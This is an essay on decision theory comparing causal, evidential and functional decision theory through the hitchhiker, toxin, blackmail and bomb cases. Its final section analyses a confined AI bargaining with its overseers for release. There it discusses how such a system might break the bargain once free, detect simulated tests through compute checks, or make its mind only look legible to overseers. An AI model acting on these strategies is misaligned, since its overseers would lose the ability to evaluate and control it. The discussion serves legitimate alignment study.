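Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Spelled out for the hitchhiker, the argument is roughly this:

1. In the desert, the traveller does best to bind herself to pay.
2. The contract helps her only by making the driver expect payment.
3. If she reliably pays without a contract, a good driver will expect payment anyway.
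4. So it is rational for her to be someone who reliably pays without a contract.
5. So it is rational for her to pay when she reaches the city.

A defender of CDT can accept everything up to the last step. Signing a contract in the desert gets the traveller a ride. She wanted to be a payer in order to get that ride, and once she reaches the city she has had it, so paying gets her nothing. CDT advises her to bind herself in the desert and to refuse to pay in the city because her acts have different effects at those two times.

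Parfit supports this reply with a case he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats and torture no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational for the man to cure himself while the robber is there. But what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

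The example refutes that general principle, but FDT may need only a narrower one. Some of what the drugged man does is a mere side effect, such as the danger that he will hurt his own children, but his refusal to open the safe is what makes the robber give up. An FDT agent would presumably say that an act is rational when the benefit depends on someone predicting that very act, as the ride depends on the driver predicting payment. Schelling's case does not settle whether this narrower principle is true.

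Parfit also objects that a theory can recommend holding a belief without giving any support to that belief. The theory that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself might recommend that people make themselves believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so will be worse for them, because people with that belief are trusted. The belief contradicts the theory, so if the theory is true, the belief is false. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the belief. The same objection applies to the argument that paying the driver must be rational because CDT would recommend a contract. If CDT is right, the traveller should refuse to pay, and if it is wrong, its recommendation of a contract does not support paying.

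Yudkowsky and Soares write that the argument from precommitment has force because FDT agents end up with more of what they want, so their case does not ultimately rest on CDT's approval of contracts. They also think that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent who could change how she decides would stop following CDT in future problems. They report that two defenders of CDT, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

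Parfit would not regard it as a defect either. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she regularly works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would find her work boring and her life would be worse. On the theory he is discussing, each bout of overwork is irrational, but it would also be irrational for Kate to change the desire that leads to it. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". A traveller who has made herself trustworthy could defend paying the $1,000 in the same way. She pays freely and gets nothing in return, but drivers pick her up because she is the sort of person who pays.

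So Parfit and an FDT agent can agree about which traveller it is best to be. Their disagreement matters in practice for a traveller who never acquired the disposition to pay but reaches the city because the driver made a mistake. She may realise there that she would have liked to bind herself. FDT recommends that she pay, and CDT that she keep the money.

Parfit's account of ability also fits the test that separated Ruth from Clara. He has Kate say that, in the sense that matters for what a person ought to do, she was unable to act differently only if doing so would have been impossible *whatever* her desires and dispositions had been. By this standard, a trustworthy traveller is able to refuse to pay.

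### Whether one can intend to do what one will have no reason to do

The CDT traveller would save her life if she could decide in the desert to pay and honestly say so, even if she reconsidered in the city. But Parfit says he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

The toxin puzzle, discussed earlier, is a purer test of this. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to, and the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before the time to drink it.

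The offer looks like easy money until she notices that by the afternoon she will already either have the million or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she plans to intend now and change her mind later, she does not intend to drink. She considers binding herself, for instance by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, but the contract excludes such arrangements, along with hypnosis and forgetting. She looks for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, and finds either that there were no earlier winners or that they drank less often than the losers did. As midnight approaches, she can only grit her teeth and repeat that she will drink it.

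She can drink the toxin, and she would happily put up with the illness for a million dollars, but she seems unable to intend to drink it. According to Kavka, an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to *drink*, and intentions depend on reasons to act, much as beliefs depend on evidence and not on rewards for believing. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* proposes a more exact principle, that a person cannot intend to do something later if she believes that she will then have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it intentionally.

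The person in Kavka's toxin puzzle can certainly drink the toxin but cannot decide in advance to drink it. Jane, the hiker at the creek, has the opposite problem, since she can decide to ford the creek but doubts that she can get across.

David Gauthier argues that a person can form the intention to drink the toxin. Once she has sincerely formed it, he says, the rational act the next day is the one that both makes her life go as well as possible and is compatible with her commitment, so she should drink. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises this answer and a similar one by Edward McClennen.

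FDT may lead to Gauthier's conclusion by another route. Suppose that the agent can intend to drink only if she expects to drink, and that she knows how she reasons. Then her intention at midnight depends on what her decision function will return in the afternoon. The scanner plays the role of the driver, and drinking the toxin corresponds to paying the fee. An FDT agent would drink it, and because she knows this at midnight, she can intend to. This conclusion depends on the supposition that intending to drink requires expecting to drink. If past winners really drank less often than past losers, people can evidently have the intention without drinking, and an FDT agent would then have no reason to drink. Kavka himself mentions an exception for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. An FDT agent would act as they do, but not out of pride.

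The CDT traveller cannot sincerely promise in the desert that she will pay, even though she would be able to pay once she reached the city.

| Traveller | Can sincerely promise in the desert | Can refuse in the city | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT agent without a contract | No | Yes | No |
| CDT or EDT agent with an irrevocable bank transfer | Yes | No | Yes |
| FDT agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

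### Mechanical blackmail

In the cases so far, an agent who reliably gives up a small sum gets a large reward. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein, the agent does better if she reliably refuses to hand over a small sum.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for the agent to wire the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer does not want to be exposed, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

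CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer, because $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so these agents are safe targets. Both would pay for a chance to bind themselves in advance to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without binding herself. She reasons that if her decision function returned "refuse" on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and never started the program.

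If the blackmailer never errs, the FDT agent loses nothing, because no letter comes. Suppose instead that she always recognises someone who would pay, but has a probability *e* of wrongly expecting payment from someone who would refuse. A payer then loses $1,000 for certain and a refuser loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when *e* is below 0.1%.

| Blackmailer's error rate *e* | Average loss if she would pay | Average loss if she would refuse | FDT |
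|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 | refuse |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pay |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09% as an example of an error rate at which she refuses. They then write that she pays at 0.011%, which does not fit their own payoffs, because refusing at that rate would cost her only $110 on average. They may have meant 0.11%.

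FDT therefore does not always recommend defying blackmailers. The agent pays a blackmailer who is wrong about refusers 1% of the time, even though a driver with the same error rate is accurate enough for her to pay for a ride. Refusing blackmail requires a more accurate predictor because she stands to lose more if the prediction is wrong. A policy of refusing risks a million dollars to save $1,000, whereas a policy of paying the driver risks $1,000 to gain a million. She would also pay a blackmailer who starts the program against everyone, because refusing would not make the letter less likely.

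Parfit had described a similar case, in which everyone is self-interested and unable to deceive others. A person could then profit by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats even at a cost to himself. Such people might even enslave the rest. The defence is to become a known "threat-ignorer", whom nobody gains by threatening. Parfit does not think the benefits of this disposition show that ignoring a threat is rational.

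FDT's advice is hardest to accept when a letter does come. With an error rate of 0.09%, a few refusers receive one. Each knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, that the program is running, and that $1,000 would stop it. FDT still recommends refusing and losing the million. The next section discusses the bomb case, which raises the same objection with a worse disaster.

A blackmailer who never errs sends no letter to anyone who would refuse, so it is less clear what the advice to refuse is for. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT) addresses this in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an unnamed correspondent. They discuss a different letter, sent by a predictor who knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either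 there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay.

An EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, an agent who would pay loses $1,000,000 in the 10% of cases with termites and $1,000 in the other 90%, an average of $100,900. An agent who would refuse loses $100,000 on average.

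The correspondent objects that someone holding the letter could apparently guarantee a house without termites by paying. Soares replies that she should reason as though she did not yet know whether her situation is consistent. To make the forecast, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter in a house without termites. By being someone who would refuse in that scenario, she ensures that it never occurs. In his view every choice works this way, because a deterministic agent who picks the best act makes all the others inconsistent with how she is built. The claim about choice in general is plausible, but the reply ensures that she never actually loses by refusing only if the predictor is perfect. With a fallible blackmailer, the few refusers who are misjudged would still lose by refusing.

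### Whether the problems are fair

Gibbard and Harper, and separately Lewis, responded to the argument that one-boxers get rich. They said that such problems reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems do. A mind reader could give a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She could also reward people for always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. No theory does best in every problem of this kind, and nobody should use these problems to choose a theory.

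They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair. They believe FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, and say they have not been able to construct a counterexample.

The hitchhiker problem counts as fair only if "behaviour" includes what the traveller would do in a city she may never reach. If she dies in the desert because she would have refused to pay, she never actually refuses, so a defender of CDT can say that she dies because of her character rather than anything she chose. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the driver cares only about whether she would pay, and that people have some control over how they act even if they have none over which decision theory they follow.

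The two sides also disagree about whom to compare, and counting winnings cannot settle that disagreement. Suppose that 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet a driver who is right 99% of the time. About 990 payers and 10 refusers reach the city, where each refuser is $1,000 richer than each payer. Across everyone who met a driver, however, the payers are $979,010 better off on average. Defenders of CDT think that a choice should be judged against the alternatives available to someone in the same position, which favours the refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the payers because they judge a way of deciding by how people who use it fare from the start.

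Soares argues in the MIRI exchange that if it is unfair to criticise CDT for its choices in these problems, it is hard to see how anyone could be criticised for a wrong choice, since every agent could say that her decision theory determined what she chose. This seems too quick, because a defender of CDT can still criticise people whose acts *cause* worse results than other acts would have, which covers nearly all ordinary mistakes.

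Yudkowsky and Soares admit their definition of a fair problem has a gap. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what people do, so the problem meets the definition, yet the FDT agent always loses while a CDT agent might win. They think the proper comparison is with a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of herself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

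## The bomb case: choosing a known disaster because a predictor rarely errs

An agent who refuses blackmail loses a million dollars if the blackmailer has misjudged her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an agent who follows FDT gives up her life to save $100.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulated agent took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). She left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box, and so had planted the bomb.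 The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT both recommend the right box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left. If the agent's decision function returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100.

Both boxes are options for her, since nothing would stop her from taking either if she were inclined to. The theories assign different values to taking the left box.

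### Two sums for one act

MacAskill doesn't assign a dollar value to the agent's life. Suppose that dying would be as bad for her as losing $10 million. She can see the bomb, so she knows that taking the left box would be as bad as losing $10 million, while taking the right box would cost her $100.

The other calculation compares policies for what to do on seeing a bomb. If her policy is to take the right box, the predictor almost certainly foresees this and puts a bomb in the left box, and she pays $100. If her policy is to take the left box, the predictor almost certainly leaves that box empty and she pays nothing, but she dies if the predictor errs.

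| Predictor's error rate | Average loss if she would take the right box | Average loss if she would take the left box | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁴ | $100 | less than a trillionth of a cent | left |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 | $10 | left |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | about equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1,000 | right |

The predictor is therefore far more accurate than she has to be for FDT to recommend the left box. At her actual error rate, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent values their own life at more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

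As with the hitchhiker, which choice does better depends on which agents one compares. Across all agents, those who would take the left box do better on average. Among those who see a bomb, those who take the right box live and those who take the left box die. The dispute is over which comparison one should use to evaluate the option.

MacAskill thinks the second obviously does. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields the most. On this view, she does not need to calculate expected utilities. He expects some readers to object that nobody should be completely certain of any matter of fact, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. The climb up Olympus, which Soares and Levinstein recommend, does not violate the principle, because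 the climber does not know where Death will be.

In comments on the critique, Abram Demski replied that the agent is like a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and that losing does not show the bet was a mistake. He thinks we should judge a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has seen anything. He also thinks anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to face it.

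The analogy is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. The agent is more like a gambler who has seen the dice and can still withdraw her stake. Good odds alone don't explain why she should leave it in. FDT's defenders also have to say that she was offered those odds only because she would not withdraw.

MacAskill also objects that Demski's standard would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. He says the standard would have her choose avocado, because it judges her choice by her earlier probabilities. Demski answers that a policy can assign different acts to different evidence, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" does best by her earlier probabilities. This seems right, because someone who follows such a policy uses evidence in the ordinary way unless,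 as in the bomb case, somebody has forecast her response to the evidence and used the forecast to decide what she would see.

### What the simulation saw

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out in the same discussion that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw in the left box. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, it would have taken it, and the predictor would have forecast "left". A bomb would then appear only by mistake, and the real agent's response to it would not affect the forecast. She should therefore take the right box under updateless decision theory, and presumably under FDT too.

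The case works as MacAskill intends only if the simulated agent saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) therefore changes the case so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a bomb in the left box.

Dai thinks even this version leaves a problem for humans. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent might reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her, and that if she is real, the left box will kill her. She would conclude that she should take the right box. An updateless agent can't reason this way, because her utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark which person in them is her. She has to care about her copies as she does about herself. Dai considers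 this a real limitation in a theory meant for people, but not in one meant for designing an AI, which he thinks need not be selfish in this way.

Another way to avoid this conclusion is to doubt the predictor's record. Suppose the agent is sure that she would take the left box, and beforehand thought there was one chance in a billion that the predictor was an ordinary one who errs 1% of the time. When she sees the bomb, she should become almost certain that the predictor is ordinary. But this possibility added only one in 100 billion to the overall chance of error, so taking the left box is still the better policy by her earlier probabilities. Taking the right box would be the better policy only if she had put the chance of error above about one in 100,000 from the start.

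### Acts that the agent knows to be worse

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main example is a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, although FDT tells her to refuse if the blackmailer is accurate enough. He considers it irrelevant that refusers rarely face blackmail, because not being blackmailed "isn't on the table" as an option for her.

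This objection is about options. The victim can pay or refuse, and she knows that refusing will ruin her. FDT gives refusing a high value mostly because of scenarios in which there is no threat to refuse. Similarly, it gives taking the left box a high value almost entirely because of scenarios in which the box contains no bomb. Schwarz finds it odd to evaluate an act by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it.

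He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that they evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it, rather than that the agent does it. This would make the theory clearer, but would not explain why an agent who can see the bomb should base her choice on that supposition.

Defenders of FDT reply that such an agent almost never faces the bomb. When a reader made this point to Schwarz, he agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks it is fairer to test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admits he cannot prove it is the right one. So the reply answers the charge that FDT agents do badly overall, but not the charge that this agent knowingly does what is worse for her.

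Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks the reply is unavailable. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 40, and never existing 0. Let *p* be the probability that his father would have had no children if FDT had recommended having none.

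Have children: 40

Have none: (1 − *p*) × 100

If *p* is above 60%, an FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent has none and enjoys a life worth 100, because he already exists. One reader objected that the father cannot have faced the same choice unless the grandfather did too, and so on. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced it. This is enough to apply CDT and EDT, but what FDT implies is less clear, since Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to work out what a father would have chosen if FDT had recommended something else.

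In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz questions whether FDT agents do better even on average. He imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and everyone takes both boxes. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem therefore leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition makes this case unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since the demon in each problem rewards a disposition. A reader replied that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, while demons like Schwarz's are rare. If so, FDT's advantage depends on what the world is like and is not a general mark of rationality.

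### Choosing a procedure

Another defence is that the agent is really choosing a procedure for making decisions, and the best procedure implies taking the left box. MacAskill thinks this changes the subject, because CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, and a standard for right acts can differ from a good procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who wants to win follows advice such as not bringing out the queen too early. Yudkowsky and Soares often assess procedures, by comparing how well agents do over time if they follow a theory. MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on the world, and that no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment.

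MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we assess. Being a person who would take the left box can then be right even though taking it is wrong. Parfit said much the same about paying the driver. Demski replies that one of the things we can assess is an algorithm's output for a given input. If the predictor runs the same algorithm, "left" is the best output, even by MacAskill's method. But MacAskill can accept this and still say that taking the left box is wrong. Demski's defence shows that FDT gives sensible advice about procedures. It answers the objection from Guaranteed Payoffs only if the right act is always the one that the best procedure returns, which MacAskill denies.

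*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise in which FDT describes what people should commit to, while other theories describe which acts are rational. On this view, everyone should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In the post's retelling of the bomb case, the agent is terrified and reaches for the right box, but can't take it because her commitment is too strong.

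That ending makes her behaviour easier to understand, but it also changes her options. If she could not decide on the right box no matter what she wanted, she is like the swimmer with a phobia of water, and telling her which box to take is pointless. Schwarz makes the similar point that people who bind themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem are carrying out a plan when the time comes, not making a decision. FDT's bolder claim is that an agent who can still take the right box should take the left one.

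### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill's remaining objections apply even to ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. Most ways of predicting people do not involve running anything like their decision functions. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where a player comes from. An FDT agent would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

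Demski is not sure that one-boxing is right against such a weak predictor. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right *if* there is subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. Both replies are consistent with FDT, but accepting either means that FDT supports one-boxing in fewer problems than EDT does.

The distinction between dependence and correlation also seems to make FDT's recommendations jump arbitrarily. If some physical process both makes people likely to take one box and puts money in the box, the case is like the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. If a person instead observes the process, infers what the player will do, and puts the money in the box herself, the FDT agent takes only one box, provided this counts as a forecast of the right kind. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in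 between, where the observer understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point in the series, a tiny physical difference would change FDT's recommendation.

Demski replies that every theory has such points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their order. FDT's recommendation can change just as gradually if the agent is unsure whether the forecast depends on her function. Let *r* be her probability that it does, in which case it is 99% accurate. Otherwise the contents of the box are independent of her function. One-boxing gains her $979,000 in the first case and loses her $1,000 in the second, so it is better when:

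979,000*r* > 1,000 × (1 − *r*)

This holds when *r* is above about 0.1%. The values of the two acts change smoothly with *r*, even though the recommendation switches at a single value of *r*.

But *r* makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the forecast depends on her function, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which works out the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines settles which description is correct. The same would be true of the agent and the predictor's simulation, so whether FDT recommends one-boxing would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

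Looser definitions of "the same algorithm" create the opposite problem. If two systems run the same algorithm whenever some mapping links their physical states to the same steps of a calculation, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined the function giving a different output.

Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge. He says he also needs facts about which computations are running for other purposes, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. That gives him a reason to hope for a solution but does not supply one, and it will not persuade people who think consciousness depends on something other than computation.

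### Armstrong's pragmatic version

In July 2026, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of FDT that does not define sameness of algorithm. It relies instead on matches between processes that an agent can find, test and use. Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
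2. She looks for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each match, she finds the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also fixes what the matching process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it is worth more than the CDT act. If none is, she does what CDT recommends.

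The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's, whatever the sign means. The agent can ignore the US economy unless somebody finds a match that she could use. To find matches, Armstrong would use ordinary methods, such as comparing code, trying many inputs to make the two processes diverge, and running randomised trials of a supposed predictor.

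This largely answers the objection about algorithms, because the agent needs only a usable relabelling, not the one correct interpretation. It also explains the jumps. Armstrong's agent takes both boxes against a predictor who looks only at nationality, and usually against a shrewd person with good instincts. She takes one box against a predictor who simulates her. If she became clever enough to tell whether she was in the simulation, she would take one box there and both boxes in reality. Armstrong accepts these jumps because each comes from a change in which matches the agent can use.

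Armstrong's version still needs the third step's assumption that by choosing a policy, the agent also fixes what a matching process does, even if that process finished long ago. A two-boxer can agree that the simulation matches her perfectly but deny that she now has any control over it. So his proposal answers neither Guaranteed Payoffs nor Schwarz's complaint about acts known to be worse.

It might still save some agents from the bomb. Suppose the bomb is there whenever the supposed match is not real. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, taking the left box is better than paying $100 only if the agent is more than 99.999% sure that the match is real. Ordinary testing would rarely make her that confident. But MacAskill can stipulate that she is, and then she would presumably take the left box.

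### Whether the bomb case is a game

Armstrong responds to the bomb case by arguing that some predictors turn a decision problem into a game. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts only what the agent will do. In the bomb case, she has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb and a note, even though an agent who would take the left box will almost certainly see neither. The predictor therefore behaves like another player who responds to the agent's strategy.

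Armstrong compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts companies' data and demands a ransom. Like the blackmailer in the previous section, the criminal attacks only those he expects to pay. Very rarely, he misjudges a company, which refuses to pay and loses its data. Players in games often accept a loss in one situation to gain in others, so Armstrong thinks FDT's advice should not seem bizarre. Critics judge the agent's choice in the unlucky situation, while defenders judge her whole policy, and Armstrong does not think the word "rational" settles who is right.

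The comparison makes the advice more familiar, but game theory does not clearly support it. Demski notes that if the bomb case is written as a one-player game, FDT picks the strategy with the best expected result from the start, while CDT picks one that is also best from every point the player might reach. Game theorists often require the second kind, since it is hard to see why a player would carry out a threat once it no longer benefits her. The company might still refuse to discourage other criminals, but MacAskill's agent has no such reason, because the predictor is dead and nobody else will learn which box she took.

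## An AI system released on a forecast of its behaviour

People who build AI systems are in a position somewhat like that of the predictor in the bomb case. They forecast how a system will behave and use the forecast to decide whether to train it further, release it or restrict it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a predictor to work from a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. On that account, programmers who act on accurate predictions of a system's choices put that system in a Newcomb-like problem.

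### Release in exchange for half

In 2022, Soares used a case of this kind to argue that following FDT would not by itself make an agent kind to people. In the case, overseers have confined a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a goal worthless to everyone else. The system gets nothing while it is confined. If the overseers release it, it can take over everything within reach, and nobody will be able to stop it. They would release it on the understanding that it will leave half of what it gains to humanity.

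Soares thinks such a system would deceive its overseers or break out through their computers, so the case needs the generous assumption that it can do neither. Under that assumption, the case is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, with the system as the traveller and the overseers as the driver. The overseers want much more from the system than the driver wants from the traveller, and the system can refuse to provide it once it is free.

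Let everything within reach be worth 1 to the system. Let *a* be the chance that the overseers release it if it would keep the bargain, and *b* the chance that they release it if it would break the bargain.

Would keep: *a* × ½

Would break: *b* × 1

An FDT agent that cares only about its own gains therefore keeps the bargain only if *a* is more than twice *b*.

Suppose the overseers release the system exactly when they forecast that it will keep the bargain, and their forecast is right with probability *q* whether or not the system would keep it. Then *a* is *q* and *b* is 1 − *q*. If the overseers ask for a share *s*, the system keeps the bargain when (1 − *s*) × *a* exceeds *b*, so *q* has to exceed 1/(2 − *s*). For a share of one half, *q* has to exceed two thirds. The driver in the desert needed to be right only slightly more than half the time, because the fare was a thousandth of what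 the ride was worth.

| Share the system gives up | Accuracy the overseers need |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

### Overseers who like the odds

Soares thinks real overseers would fall short of two-thirds accuracy because of how they would decide. He first imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone puts the million in the box for every player. An FDT agent takes both boxes here, because the contents don't depend on what it would do.

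He then imagines overseers who study a system they only partly understand. It looks to them like the sort of agent that keeps bargains, and they put the chance that it is one at 50%. A 50% chance of half of everything is worth a quarter of everything to them, which is more than they expect from the next system somebody builds, so they release this one.

They would have released the system on the same reasoning even if it were going to betray them, because it would have looked the same. So *a* and *b* are equal, and an FDT agent breaks the bargain, because breaking it gets the system everything and keeping it gets only half.

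| How the overseers decide | *a* | *b* | Keep | Break | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can see what it would do | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | keep |
| They have fairly good tests | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | keep |
| Their tests miss more traitors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | break |
| They release it because the odds look acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | break |

The overseers' estimate of 50% is therefore self-defeating. If the system follows FDT and cares only about paperclips, the overseers give it a reason to break the bargain by releasing it on that estimate. The estimate might still be sound if it rested on other evidence, such as that half of all such systems value keeping their word. Releasing one could then be a reasonable gamble because of that evidence, not because of the bargain.

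Both *a* and *b* describe a particular system, though they are easy to misread as release rates for honest and dishonest systems as groups. Suppose the overseers reject every system that came from a training method known to produce liars. They will release a larger proportion of the honest systems than of the dishonest ones. But if a particular system came from some other method, they would have released it whatever it was going to do, so for that system *a* equals *b*. Soares insists that we hold the system's code fixed and ask whether the overseers' decision depends on whether that code leads to sharing or betrayal.

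A system that stands to gain from the bargain has a reason to make its mind easy for the overseers to read, but Soares thinks it has a stronger reason to make its mind only look easy to read. It might include a small component that a more capable reader could interpret but the overseers couldn't. It could then keep bargains with the more capable reader and break them with the overseers, who would see a mind they mostly understood.

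### What CDT and EDT agents do after release

Once they are free, CDT and EDT agents both break the bargain because the release has already happened and they already know about it. They refuse to pay the driver for the same reasons. Overseers who can foresee that the agents will break the bargain will keep both confined.

As in the desert, either agent would bind itself beforehand if it could, for example by having the overseers install code that automatically hands over half and that the agent can't remove. This is worth doing if release is more than twice as likely when the agent is bound, which is the same condition as before.

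A CDT agent might also share without binding itself if it can't tell whether its release is real. The overseers could place it in a simulated world and release it only if it shares there. Let *t* be the agent's probability that it is still in the simulation, and suppose it expects to stay unsure and to keep sharing after a real release. Sharing is then worth ½ in either situation. Taking everything is worth 1 if the release is real and 0 if it is a test, so its expected value is 1 − *t*. The agent therefore shares if *t* is above ½. Its reasoning is ordinary causal reasoning, because sharing in a test causes its release.

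Soares doubts that this would work on a highly capable system. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation the overseers could run, so the system could check whether it is in a simulation by attempting calculations that need that much power. A system that expects to recognise the real world can share in every test and take everything afterwards. Because it passes the tests whatever it would do later, *a* and *b* are again equal.

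### Objections to Soares

One reader of Soares's post agreed that decision theory would not win people half of everything, but thought he had answered the wrong question. The reader hoped that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on them. To see how the inequality bears on this dispute, let *r* be the system's probability that the overseers' decision tracked its own. If it did, they release the system only if it would share, and if not, they release it whether or not it would share.

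Would share: 1 − *s*

Would not share: 1 − *r*

The system gives up a share *s* only if *r* is greater than *s*. Giving up half of everything therefore requires an *r* above one half, while giving up a millionth requires just over one in a million. It seems rash to claim that overseers who studied the system at length had less than that chance of tracking its choice.

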